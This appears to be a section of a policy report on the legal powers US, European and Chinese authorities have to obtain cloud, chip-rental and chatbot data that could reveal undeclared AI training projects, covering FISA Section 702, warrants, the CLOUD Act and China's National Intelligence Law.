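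In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York held that the government may collect an American's messages without a warrant when it is lawfully targeting the foreigner at the other end. But a later search of the database for that American is a separate event and must itself be reasonable. The court compared an unlimited power to search so much stored material to a general warrant, the open-ended authority to search that the Fourth Amendment forbids. It sent the case back for the lower court to examine the searches.

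In February 2025 the lower court ruled that such searches normally need a warrant. The government relied on an exception for foreign intelligence, which applies when a warrant would probably delay the collection of urgent information. The judge rejected this argument because the FBI had searched over many months, with no fast-moving plot and no evidence about to disappear. The judge still allowed the evidence against Hasbajrami, because the agents had followed rules that the surveillance court approved and could not have known in 2011 that they needed a warrant. No other court has required a warrant for these searches, and the surveillance court held in 2024 that the Constitution does not require one. A second appeal was pending in March 2026.

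The government mainly objects that a search of the database is often the first step in assessing a threat, before anyone has the probable cause that a judge would require. Officials have also warned that a warrant rule would force agents to ignore information they already lawfully hold. The critics in Just Security answer that a few thousand searches a year would not overwhelm the courts. Most proposals would also let the FBI check without a warrant whether an American had been in contact with a target. By the critics' reading of official figures, this would remove 62% to 98% of warrant applications.

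The timing argument is stronger for hidden AI projects than it was in Hasbajrami's case. An agent checking whether a foreign team has a partner in California would usually be acting on suspicion alone. Since AI development is generally legal, there may be no crime to show probable cause for. But that also makes the search harder to defend, since the agent would be reading an American researcher's private mail because of lawful work.

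### Repeal, renewal and individual court orders

Section 702 has always had an expiry date, and the latest extension ran to 12 June 2026. CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026) reported that another extension failed in the Senate a week before that date, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats in voting against it. Democratic support had collapsed in the spring after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

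According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the 2008 law provides that any order, authorisation or directive already in force continues until it expires. The court reportedly gave its latest one-year approval in March 2026, and the Brennan Center calculates that it runs until 17 March 2027. Providers also keep their legal protection, and the court can still enforce directives. The court accepted similar wording in 2008, when a company disputed a directive after the 2007 law expired.

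During these months the agencies can presumably add new targets under the existing certifications, since the old rules still govern those certifications. It is less clear whether the government can compel new providers, because the transition clause preserves directives that it has issued. A company that received its first directive after 12 June, such as a small AI company or colocation business, could argue that no law authorised the directive.

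Supporters of the law are trying to renew it before January, when a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers meets. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan by Republican Senator Mike Rounds to attach renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants a vote before January, and expects "a very different 702" if Congress waits. In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant rule, says he has never felt so close to real reform.

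By 18 November negotiators had not settled whether the defence bill would include Section 702, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported no decision when it appeared on 4 December. One House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend the old law unchanged, while S. 3893 would add a warrant requirement. The Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA have urged Congress to act. The government says more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, the morning intelligence summary, relies on information from Section 702. This is evidence that the law is useful for the subjects it already covers, but it has little bearing on AI projects outside them.

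If Congress does nothing before the approval expires, the government will generally have to use Title I of FISA for surveillance through US companies, one target at a time. After the Attorney General approves an application, an official must identify or describe the target, swear to the facts, say what information the agency wants and for how long, and propose rules to protect Americans. A judge must then find probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds in the facts, to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and that it uses or is about to use the account or place to be monitored. In January 2025 the court refused an FBI application because the bureau had not shown the required link between the target and every account or place it wanted to monitor.

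Section 702 lets an analyst target a foreigner who is likely to have useful information, but Title I requires the agency to show that the target belongs to or works for a foreign power. A private AI team would often fail the Title I test. A laboratory directed by a foreign ministry should qualify. A team with private investors and no official ties probably would not, however dangerous its system, unless it was also involved in terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. If the agency suspected secret state backing, it would need evidence of that backing before it could collect the messages most likely to prove it. The President can authorise some surveillance without a judge, but only of communication channels used only by foreign powers, or of technical signals from property that they openly control.

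Executive Order 12333, which covers intelligence work outside these statutes, allows collection abroad whether or not Section 702 is renewed. On 6 June the chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to identify the targets it might lose, look for other ways to reach them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Any such list would draw on more than 300,000 people and groups, and the agencies would have to decide which were worth a separate court application. A small AI team considered dangerous because of a forecast about its methods would probably rank low on the list.

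## Warrants, national security letters and orders across borders

Section 702 has never allowed an agency to target a team in Boston, or a group of US citizens working in Lisbon. Title I orders require a link to a foreign power, and ODNI counts only 49 US persons among the targets of FISA's individual court orders in 2025. An investigator would have to rely on ordinary criminal law and the FBI's powers against spies and terrorists to pursue a privately funded team of Americans with no foreign sponsor.

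### What each order requires and yields

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 governs how US authorities obtain customer data from companies that carry messages or store and process files. The government must meet a higher standard to obtain more revealing data. The table lists the thresholds from the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* and, for national security letters, from its *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*.

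| Power | Who approves it | What the government must show | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency official | Relevance to an inquiry that the issuer has authority to conduct | Name, address, login times, network addresses, types of service, payment details |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Relevance to an investigation of international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities | Name, address, length of service, telephone billing records |
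| Court order | A judge | Specific facts giving reasonable grounds to believe the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records about the customer, but in practice no content |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause to believe the account holds evidence of a crime | Messages, files, code and other content |

If a team rents chips, investigators would learn from a subpoena who pays, where the team logs in from and which services it uses. Those records might be enough to show that an account rents eight H100s. Investigators would probably need a court order to get records of how heavily the chips were used, and they would need a warrant to get the team's code.

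The Act's wording still lets the government use a subpoena or court order to get messages more than 180 days old and some stored files, if it notifies the customer. Investigators can rarely rely on this now. In 2010 a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Warshak* that the Fourth Amendment protects email stored with a provider, and technology companies have since routinely required a warrant before releasing content.

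Investigators can also ask a provider to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and can renew the request once for another 90. They don't need a judge's approval, but the provider hands nothing over until it receives a proper order. Preservation matters for a small project because a worried team can quickly delete its files.

It is doubtful that a national security letter can compel an email company to produce its logs, because the relevant statute mentions electronic transaction records in its opening clause but omits them from the list of what the FBI may request. Under other laws, the FBI can send similar letters to banks and credit agencies, which it could use to trace a project's payments in a suspected spying case.

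The FBI may not investigate a US person solely for speech or other activities protected by the First Amendment, so it could not lawfully investigate a researcher just for publicly vowing to ignore an AI treaty. National security letters often come with a gag order, which the recipient can challenge in court. The Justice Department reports that in 2025 the FBI used these letters to make 7,519 requests about 1,962 US persons, excluding requests for subscriber details only. All 29,203 requests made through the letters that year had to concern terrorism or foreign intelligence activity.

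FISA also has a provision for business records, but Congress let the broad version expire in March 2020. According to ODNI, in most investigations opened since then the government can demand records only from airlines and other carriers, hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, and must have specific facts suggesting that the person the records concern is a foreign power or its agent. Such records could show who rented a storage unit full of servers for a foreign ministry, but the narrower provision does not cover chip dealers or cloud companies.

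### The missing offence

No federal law makes it a crime to train an AI system, which weakens every power in the table. A warrant requires probable cause that the account holds evidence of a crime. Even if the FBI could prove that five Americans were secretly training a powerful model, a judge would still have to ask what crime they had committed. A court order has a lower threshold but still requires a criminal investigation, as do a grand jury subpoena and a warrant to search the team's premises or enter its computers remotely.

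Investigators might find another offence. Someone who smuggles chips breaks export law, an employee who leaves with an AI company's code may be stealing trade secrets, and a customer who rents chips with stolen card details commits fraud. Helping to develop a biological weapon is also a federal crime. But a team that buys eight chips from an American dealer and uses them in Ohio exports nothing and need not lie to anyone. Even when there is such an offence, a warrant must describe what the agents may look for, and evidence of card fraud doesn't obviously include a model's training records.

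A treaty such as the one drafted by Scher and colleagues would not be enough by itself, because Congress would have to pass a law before anyone in the United States could go to prison for breaking it. If Congress made it a crime to train a model with more than 10²² operations without approval, a grand jury could subpoena the billing details of a suspicious cloud customer. The bill alone would be weak evidence, since it shows only the maximum amount of computation the chips could have done, but it might still justify a court order for the records of chip use. If those records showed weeks of steady work at high speed, prosecutors would have a reasonable case for a warrant to read the customer's files.

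The draft treaty's ban on algorithm research would be much harder to enforce through a provider's logs, since an experiment may use very little computing and leave no telling pattern. A U.S. law imposing the ban would also face a First Amendment challenge, because research papers are speech and federal appeals courts have treated source code as a form of speech too.

Congress could instead require a licence for certain AI work and give the regulator its own subpoena power. The Stored Communications Act accepts an administrative subpoena if a federal statute authorises it, so the regulator could get names and payment details without suspecting a crime. Such subpoenas must stay within the agency's statutory authority. Immigration and Customs Enforcement withdrew some that exceeded its authority after users went to court or companies resisted, according to EFF, a US digital rights group. The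 regulator would still need a warrant to read anyone's code, and a warrant requires a suspected offence.

### Demands on AI companies for chatbot data

An AI assistant's log may be the fullest record of a small project, so it matters what legal order the government needs to obtain it. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the government needs a warrant. American courts have long treated exchanges between a person and a website as electronic communications, and have often treated search terms as content. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and model replies belong in the same category.

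The government appears to agree, though the evidence is thin. Its first known warrant application for OpenAI user data cited the Stored Communications Act, but Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have copied the wording from an earlier warrant for email. The Act's rules for storage and processing companies also arguably cover only data that the company may not use for other services, so a chatbot company that trains on its customers' conversations might fall outside them. It could still count as a company that carries messages, and the Fourth Amendment might require a warrant anyway.

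That first warrant came in a child abuse case in Maine, *U.S. v. Hoehner*. Pfefferkorn (2025) recounts in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* that an undercover agent was chatting with the unidentified administrator of several illegal websites, who described using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and replies. The government asked OpenAI to identify the account that had produced them and to provide the user's other conversations, name, address and payment data. OpenAI returned a spreadsheet. The prompts apparently had nothing to do with the crimes. The FBI has separately used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts from xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot.

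The Maine case shows how an investigator could identify a person from a fragment of text. If an informant passed on one distinctive exchange between a hidden team and its AI assistant, the AI company might be able to find the account. Investigators might also look for projects that nobody suspects yet by asking for every account that entered a certain kind of prompt. Lawyers call this a reverse warrant, because it starts from the activity and works back to the suspects.

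In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court considered a reverse warrant that police had used to make Google identify phones near a robbed credit union. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that six justices held that obtaining even two hours of a person's location data is a search under the Fourth Amendment. They left the lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) says that, after the ruling, some sensitive records that companies now release under a court order may require a warrant.

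A reverse warrant for AI research would be harder to defend than the one in *Chatrie*, where police were investigating a robbery at a known place and time. A demand for everyone who asked an assistant about a training technique would return thousands of engineers, with no reason to suspect any one of them. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account unambiguously, though it is unclear how the company would apply that to a broad search. Google ended the location demands by keeping the data on users' phones, and an AI company could also store less data.

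The companies' own reports show requests rising quickly from a small base. OpenAI received 13 requests for content in the second half of 2024 and 75 in the second half of 2025. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 for the first half of 2026. Requests for other records also rose about elevenfold over the same 18 months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, received far fewer requests.

| Company and period | Requests for other records | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
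|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

In the second half of 2025, OpenAI released data in 62 of the 75 content cases, covering 84 accounts, but in only one of the ten emergencies. In an emergency, companies may release data without an order if they believe someone faces death or serious injury. This might apply to a team helping a terrorist make a pathogen, but probably not to one considered dangerous only because of a forecast of what its system could one day do.

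These figures leave out national security demands, which companies may publish only in broad ranges. OpenAI reports between 0 and 249 demands for the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. The range covers both national security letters and FISA orders, so it does not show whether OpenAI has ever received a Section 702 directive. Any Section 702 collection from OpenAI in that period affected at most 249 accounts, while the programme had nearly 350,000 targets. Anthropic, which publishes with a year's delay, reports between 0 and 99 demands for 2024.

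Both companies tell users about a demand unless the law forbids it. An investigator who did not want to alert a hidden team would therefore need a judge's non-disclosure order along with the warrant. Anthropic also encourages agencies to approach the customer first where possible, which here would reveal the investigation.

### Data stored abroad

In 2013 US prosecutors served a warrant on Microsoft for emails it kept in Ireland, and the company refused to hand them over. Congress settled the dispute in March 2018 with the CLOUD Act, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* (2018) now requires a provider subject to US law to produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it stores the data.

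Under the CLOUD Act, a US warrant can reach the data of a Berlin team that rents chips in an American company's Frankfurt data centre. The Act changed only where the data may be, so prosecutors still need the same probable cause of a US crime. For a German team working in Germany, that would have to be a crime that US law punishes even when it is committed abroad.

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States sign agreements under which each country's authorities send orders directly to the other's companies. Mutual legal assistance, the older route, passes requests between governments and can take many months. The first agreement, with the United Kingdom, took effect in October 2022. British police investigating a team in Manchester can now order an American cloud company to produce the team's files if the case concerns an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The police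 may not target US persons or anyone located in the United States. The Act also bars partner governments from issuing orders at the US government's request, so the FBI could not ask British authorities to collect data that the FBI itself could not lawfully demand.

A provider has 14 days to ask a US court to cancel a demand for content that conflicts with another country's law. The customer must be a foreigner living outside the United States, and the other country must have a CLOUD Act agreement in force and give providers similar rights, as Britain does. The judge weighs factors including the importance of the evidence, the penalties the provider faces and whether investigators could get the data another way. The EU opened talks on an agreement in 2019, but until one is in force, a provider with a conflict under EU law can rely only on US courts' general, less predictable practice of respecting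 foreign law.

American orders for Europeans' data can conflict with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts the transfer of personal data abroad. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to transfer such data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. Other provisions allow some transfers for important public interests, but European regulators read them narrowly. An American company that receives a warrant for a Berlin researcher's chat history could risk contempt of court at home if it refuses and a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover in Europe if it complies. Model weights and training data without personal details are less of a problem, since the regulation protects information about people.

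OpenAI serves users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland through an Irish company, and generally expects authorities outside Ireland to send their requests through the Irish legal system (OpenAI, 2025). A US court would not have to accept that arrangement. It would ask whether the American company controls the data, which cannot be determined from the policy.

Inside the EU, the regulation on electronic evidence has applied since 18 August 2026 and removes much of the delay in getting data from another member state. A prosecutor in one member state can send a production order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another, wherever the data is stored. A German prosecutor, for example, no longer has to go through Irish courts to get data from a chatbot user's account. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. Orders for subscriber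 details can cover any crime, but orders for content generally require an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years, and the authorities where the provider is based can refuse some of them.

The regulation does little to help find small AI projects, because it serves criminal cases and gives intelligence agencies no new powers. The EU's AI Act, its main law on AI, punishes model developers with fines, not prison. A European prosecutor who found an undeclared training run would have no offence to prosecute, just as an American one would not.

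### Whether a sovereign cloud escapes US orders

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to European customers who worry about US access. The term has no fixed legal meaning, and the protection depends mostly on who controls the data. Storing data in Europe does not by itself protect it from US access if an American company runs the service. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent, but said that this had not happened.

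Amazon has gone further by placing its European Sovereign Cloud under separate German companies staffed by EU residents, though the American parent still owns them. US courts differ on whether "control" of data means a legal right to obtain it or the practical ability to get it. If the German staff refused to cooperate, the parent might have the legal right but not the practical ability. No published ruling has tested such an arrangement.

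A US court has much less power to obtain data from a service that a European company owns and runs, even if the service uses licensed American software. The software supplier can hand over only what it holds. The operator could still receive a US order if it does enough business in the United States.

Proton, a Swiss company that sells encrypted email and a virtual private network (VPN), answers only orders that Swiss authorities have approved, according to CyberInsider. Its VPN service has received 458 binding orders since 2017, all seeking to identify users. It disclosed nothing because it keeps no logs that could identify them. A cloud company that rents out chips would have at least billing records to disclose.

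If customers hold their own encryption keys, their stored files stay unreadable no matter who owns the cloud. To get data from a truly foreign host, US investigators would normally ask the local government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty. Many of these treaties let a government refuse if the conduct is not a crime in its own country, so a new American law against unapproved training might not be enough to get data from a server in Zurich.

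## China's National Intelligence Law and related powers

Several Chinese laws require companies to help the police and intelligence services when those agencies are lawfully protecting national security, which Chinese law defines very broadly. The agencies can demand this help without evidence of a crime or of a link to a foreign power, whereas American investigators looking into a small AI project usually need one or the other.

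The best known of these laws is the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). China's legislature adopted it on 27 June, and it took effect the next day. It applies to the state security offices under the Ministry of State Security (China's main civilian intelligence agency), the intelligence branch of the police, and military intelligence.

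### What the 2017 law requires

Foreign governments quote Article 7 most often. Under it, any organisation or citizen "shall support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law" (translation from Tanner 2017, *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*). They must also keep secret whatever they learn about that work.

Under Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law, intelligence agencies "may demand that concerned organs, organizations, or citizens provide needed support". An officer could use it to ask a cloud company which customers had rented eight or more advanced chips for a month. The article sets no minimum level of suspicion and does not require a written order.

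Article 15 allows intelligence agencies to use "technical reconnaissance", which in Chinese practice includes tapping phones, intercepting messages and secretly tracking people. The agencies must first complete strict approval procedures, but the law does not specify who gives approval or require a judge's approval.

Articles 16 and 17 matter most for a team that keeps its work off the internet. Officers with approval and identification may enter restricted places, question people, and read or take files, which for an AI team would include code and experiment notes. They may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, and install their own equipment there. They must return the property, pay for its use and compensate for any damage. Tanner notes that an earlier counter-espionage law had already granted similar powers.

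Article 28 punishes anyone who obstructs intelligence work. The police or a state security office can detain the person for up to 15 days, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. Tanner points out that the law neither defines obstruction nor distinguishes it from a simple failure to help. A cloud company that declined a request under Article 14 could not be sure whether it had committed an offence.

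The law's purposes are also broad. Article 11 directs the agencies to collect information about foreigners who endanger China's security and interests, the people they pay or instruct, and Chinese groups that collude with them. A foreign AI lab fits that description more easily than a Chinese team with Chinese funding. However, Article 2 also covers protecting economic and social development, and Tanner reads it as extending intelligence work to almost any issue.

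### Laws with more specific demands

Other statutes specify more clearly who must help, and most attach a fine to refusal.

| Provision | Who must help | Purpose | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law, Article 14 | Organisations and citizens | Intelligence work | Up to 15 days' detention, if refusal counts as obstruction |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 30 | Network operators | National security and criminal investigations | Fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
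| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Organisations and people who hold the data | National security and criminal investigations | Fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Articles 25 and 26 | People and organisations under inspection | Counter-espionage | Up to 10 days' detention and a fine of up to 30,000 yuan for deliberate obstruction |
| Counterterrorism Law, Article 18 | Telecoms and internet companies | Preventing and investigating terrorism | Fine of 200,000 yuan or more |

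Of these laws, the Cybersecurity Law is the most useful against an AI project. The amended version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security offices, keep network logs for at least six months, and check the real identity of users who want internet access, domain names, phone lines or messaging accounts.

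The term "network operator" covers anyone who owns or manages a system of computers that stores, transmits and processes information, not only telecoms companies. A five-person lab with a few connected servers in its own office would probably qualify, and would then have to give the police technical support itself.

*国家安全保障に係る主要な法制度* (2026), a translation of China's main security laws by the Japanese trade agency JETRO, puts the fine for refusing at roughly $7,000 to $74,000, plus up to about $15,000 for each manager responsible. These fines apply to operators that ignore an order to comply or whose case is serious. A large cloud company could easily pay them, so its need for licences and official goodwill is probably a stronger reason to comply.

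Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law lets the police and state security offices collect data after strict approval procedures, and the people concerned must cooperate. The law defines data as any record of information, so it covers training data, code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). According to the China Leadership Monitor, the law gives little guidance on implementation and leaves it to regions and agencies with varying technical skills. An office in Shenzhen might therefore examine an AI lab far more competently than an office in a small inland city would.

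Article 36 of the same law forbids organisations in China from giving foreign courts or police any data stored in the country without official approval. An American prosecutor who wanted a hidden lab's files from a Chinese cloud company would probably have to ask the Chinese government.

In 2023, legislators widened the Counter-Espionage Law's definition of espionage beyond state secrets to include "any other document, data, material or article" related to national security (China Daily, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC, 2023) warned that this gives the authorities wider legal grounds to access data held by American firms in China. If a Chinese AI team sent its model weights to a foreign investor, for example, officers might treat the transfer as possible espionage.

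Under this law, officers may inspect the electronic devices, facilities and programs of people and organisations, and may read and copy their data. This wording easily covers a rack of servers in a small office. The Ministry of State Security published detailed procedures in April 2024, which took effect that July. The head of a state security office at city level or above must approve each inspection, and officers must normally prepare a written notice. In an emergency, they still need that official's approval but can inspect a device on the spot after showing identification. After news reports suggested that officers would search travellers' phones at the border, the ministry said the rules concerned only people and organisations connected with counter-espionage work.

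### The duty to decrypt

Article 18 of the 2015 Counterterrorism Law requires companies to supply "technical interfaces, decryption, and other technical support assistance", as quoted in Digital Trends' *Chinese legislation directs telecom firms and ISPs to provide decryption*. An earlier draft appeared to require companies to install backdoors (hidden means of access) and report their encryption keys, and the US government objected (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). The final law dropped the backdoor requirement, but it does not specify what a company must do if only its customer holds the key.

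The explicit duty to decrypt applies only to telecoms and internet companies, and only in terrorism cases, so it would not cover an AI team with no terrorist connection. The police could still request decryption under the Cybersecurity Law's general duty of technical support, but a company could argue that this general duty does not include decryption, because the legislature mentions decryption when it wants to require it.

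On 31 January 2026 the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, published a draft law on preventing cybercrime. Article 51 of the Chinese text, available in NPC Observer's *网络犯罪防治法* (2026), would require every network operator to provide technical interfaces and decryption for national security work, criminal investigations and terrorism cases. A company that refused could be fined up to 5 million yuan, ten times the highest fine for refusing technical support under the Cybersecurity Law.

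The draft would also make the traces of a small project easier to find. Customers who house servers in someone else's building would have to register their real identity, the address of the equipment and its intended use. Cloud companies would have to look for illegal content and malicious code on their services. AI companies would have to watch for customers who use their services to commit crimes or produce malicious code in bulk, keep records and report what they find to the police. These duties are not aimed at AI research, so legally training a powerful model would not automatically trigger a report. But a company that already screened its customers for the police could be told to look for AI research too.

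Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) criticises the draft cybercrime law for making companies constantly monitor users, and for letting the authorities suspend accounts and bar people from leaving the country without meaningful oversight or redress. The draft would also let provincial or higher authorities ban an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, in which only the users hold the keys, by designating it as a tool that serves cybercrime or evades official supervision. *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain* (Nie, 2026) overstates this clause in arguing that the draft would prohibit such messaging, because a ban would depend on that designation.

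Nie expects the legislature to pass the law by late 2027. Xinhua's report on the legislature's session that ended on 6 November, *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), does not list it among the new laws.

### The dispute over Article 7

Western governments and many analysts interpret Article 7 as an open-ended duty that applies to Chinese companies abroad. Tanner argues mainly that the law marks a shift from defence to offence, because earlier statutes mostly required people to help stop foreign spies, while this one requires them to help gather intelligence. He adds that the law doesn't define "intelligence", limit "organization" to Chinese ones, or allow anyone to refuse. Article 10 also lets intelligence agencies work abroad. If this interpretation is right, the Singapore branch of a Chinese cloud company would have to hand over a foreign customer's files on request.

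Article 7 sets out a duty to support, assist and cooperate according to law, and contains no instruction to steal. Some critics overstate this duty. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes it as binding "all Chinese everywhere" and compelling them to steal secrets. Tanner, who is more careful, notes that the drafters removed "enterprises" from the list of those who must assist, though he doubts that this gives companies much practical relief.

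The US Supreme Court accepted a version of the broad reading in January 2025, when it upheld a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or have it banned. The justices relied on Congress's finding that Chinese law requires ByteDance to assist with intelligence work. They were deciding whether Congress had good enough reasons for the American law, and did not hold a trial on what Chinese law means.

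Jeremy Daum, a Yale Law School researcher who founded the website China Law Translate, argued in a 2024 essay that Article 7 is a general statement of principle and adds little to what the authorities could already do. Article 7 appears among other broad principles in the law's opening chapter, before the specific powers. The 2015 National Security Law, in a translation by Du and Yu (2020), already required citizens and organisations to provide "necessary support and assistance" to state security, police and military bodies. *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, published by the Canadian Security Intelligence Service, describes the 2017 law as the first official authorisation of intelligence work in the People's Republic, which had run intelligence services for decades without one.

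Chinese officials also defend a narrow reading of the law. The foreign ministry has pointed to Article 8, under which intelligence work must follow the law and respect human rights and the legitimate interests of organisations. In March 2019 the premier, Li Keqiang, denied that China had asked or would ask its companies to spy on other countries. The telecoms company Huawei had given US regulators an opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that Chinese law did not require the company to plant backdoors for the government. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, objected that the opinion missed the practical question of whether Huawei could resist a demand even if the law was on its side.

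Clarke's objection also limits what Daum's argument shows. If the authorities can pressure a company without Article 7, a narrow reading of Article 7 does not protect the company's customers. According to *Signaling Through National Security Lawmaking* (2025), a law review article based on interviews, China passes laws on exports, sanctions and foreign investment to send a signal, even though the government could act without them. Article 7 may likewise signal to companies that the state expects their help, although the paper does not make that claim.

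Several kinds of evidence could settle the legal question. Detailed implementing rules might define "support" or state whether the duty covers foreign subsidiaries. Tanner thought these rules would determine the law's real effect but warned that officials might keep them secret. An authentic order that cited Article 7 or 14 and demanded data stored abroad would strongly support the broad reading, as would a penalty for refusing one. If a company openly refused such an order without consequences, that would support the narrow reading.

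There are few public examples of this. In 2023 Yintao Yu, a former ByteDance executive, alleged in a US lawsuit that members of a Communist Party committee had accessed data about TikTok users in Hong Kong, which ByteDance denied. If true, the allegation would show that officials obtained data, but not which law they used. It also concerns users in Hong Kong, which is part of China. The lack of published cases is weak evidence for the narrow reading, because Article 7 requires anyone who helps with intelligence work to keep it secret and Article 29 punishes leaks.

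### Three small labs

If a team of five in Hangzhou rented chips from a Chinese cloud company, the police could ask the company for the customer's identity, payment records, logs of chip use and stored files under the Cybersecurity Law, or collect the data under the Data Security Law. The police would need to be working on national security or a criminal case, but would not need evidence that the team had committed a crime. As in the United States, no general law in China makes it a crime to train a model. The main rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt organisations that only do research. The amended Cybersecurity Law promises state support for AI research along with stronger monitoring of its risks, which an official could cite as a reason to take an interest in the team.

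If the team held its own encryption keys, the cloud company might have nothing readable to hand over. Officers could then question the team's members and inspect their laptops, which might contain the keys or unencrypted copies of the code. Holding its own keys therefore protects a team in China much less than it would protect a team abroad.

A team that owned its machines would leave no cloud records, but the National Intelligence Law would still let Chinese intelligence officers enter its building and read its files. The device-inspection rules could also apply if there was a counter-espionage reason, such as a foreign investor. Learning that the lab existed would be harder, because Chinese agencies would have as few clues as anyone else.

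These powers would help the Chinese government enforce an AI treaty against its own citizens. They would not expose a secret project run by the government itself, because the agencies that could inspect it would also be protecting it. They also do not require China to share what it finds, so other countries would depend on a treaty for access.

The hardest legal case is a foreign lab that uses a Chinese company's servers overseas. Suppose a German team rents chips in the Frankfurt data centre of a cloud company based in China. The Cybersecurity Law applies to networks inside mainland China, so its duty of assistance does not clearly cover the Frankfurt machines. The American CLOUD Act expressly covers data wherever a company stores it, but none of the Chinese provisions in the table contains similar wording. The argument that the company must hand over the team's files therefore rests mostly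 on the broad reading of Article 7.

In practice, much would depend on whether staff in China can open the data. If engineers in Hangzhou maintain the Frankfurt system and hold its passwords, officers could pressure them without involving anyone in Germany. If a separate German company runs the service and no one in China has access, the officers would need the cooperation of the German staff, who could face penalties under European data protection law if they sent personal information to China. The officers might instead try to hack the lab. The German customer cannot easily check which arrangement the company uses, although an independent audit of staff access would help.

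A foreign team can also put its records in China without renting chips there. DeepSeek stated in its 2025 privacy policy that it stores its chatbot users' data in China. A researcher in Berlin who asks that chatbot to fix training code creates a log that the Cybersecurity Law clearly covers.

### Courts, notice and the right to object

American law gives targets of intelligence collection less protection than targets of criminal investigations, so the table compares China's powers with both Section 702 and an ordinary search warrant.

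| | Section 702 | US search warrant | Chinese national security powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | A court approves yearly rules, and analysts choose the targets | A judge approves each search | Officials inside the agencies |
| What they must establish | The target is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have intelligence on a certified subject | Probable cause to believe there is evidence of a crime | A lawful national security purpose, with no stated level of suspicion |
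| Whether the target finds out | Rarely, except when prosecutors use the evidence | Often, unless a judge orders secrecy | No general right to know, though the owner normally sees a device inspection |
| Whether a company can object before it complies | Yes, in the surveillance court | Yes, in an ordinary court | The law sets out no procedure |

National security letters, which need no judge's approval and often come with a gag order, look more like the Chinese system. But a company that receives one can ask a court to review both the demand and the secrecy. American courts sometimes rule against the government, as the surveillance court did in 2022 over which companies Section 702 covered.

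China's National Intelligence Law gives everyone, including companies, the right to report officers who exceed their powers. The authorities must investigate, report the result to the person who complained and prevent retaliation. Tanner warns that companies may be able to complain only to the agencies themselves, and that the law provides no way to suspend an improper demand or file a lawsuit. He also wonders how strongly Chinese lawyers would contest a demand, since rules issued in 2016 punish lawyers for statements that the authorities consider a threat to national security.

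Nie argues that the fines and short detentions in the draft cybercrime law would bypass the courts, because the police impose them without a trial. The police do punish first, but Chinese law allows a later appeal. Under the Counter-Espionage Law, a person who is penalized has 60 days to request an official review and can then sue within 15 days of the result. A cloud company would usually have to refuse a demand, accept the punishment and then fight it in a court system led by the Communist Party, so handing over a small AI lab's files would be much safer.

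Secrecy rules also make abuses harder to discover. NKK's *Kinas underrättelselag* (2025), a briefing from Sweden's national knowledge centre on China, notes that the authorities now protect "work secrets" as well as state secrets. The new category covers less sensitive information whose release might still cause harm, and the centre says it makes the limits of secrecy less clear. An employee who wanted to warn a customer about a request could not easily tell whether doing so was a crime. US agencies publish yearly counts of their targets and searches, and released court opinions have revealed many of the FBI's improper searches. The Chinese government publishes no comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell how often its agencies make such requests or companies refuse them.

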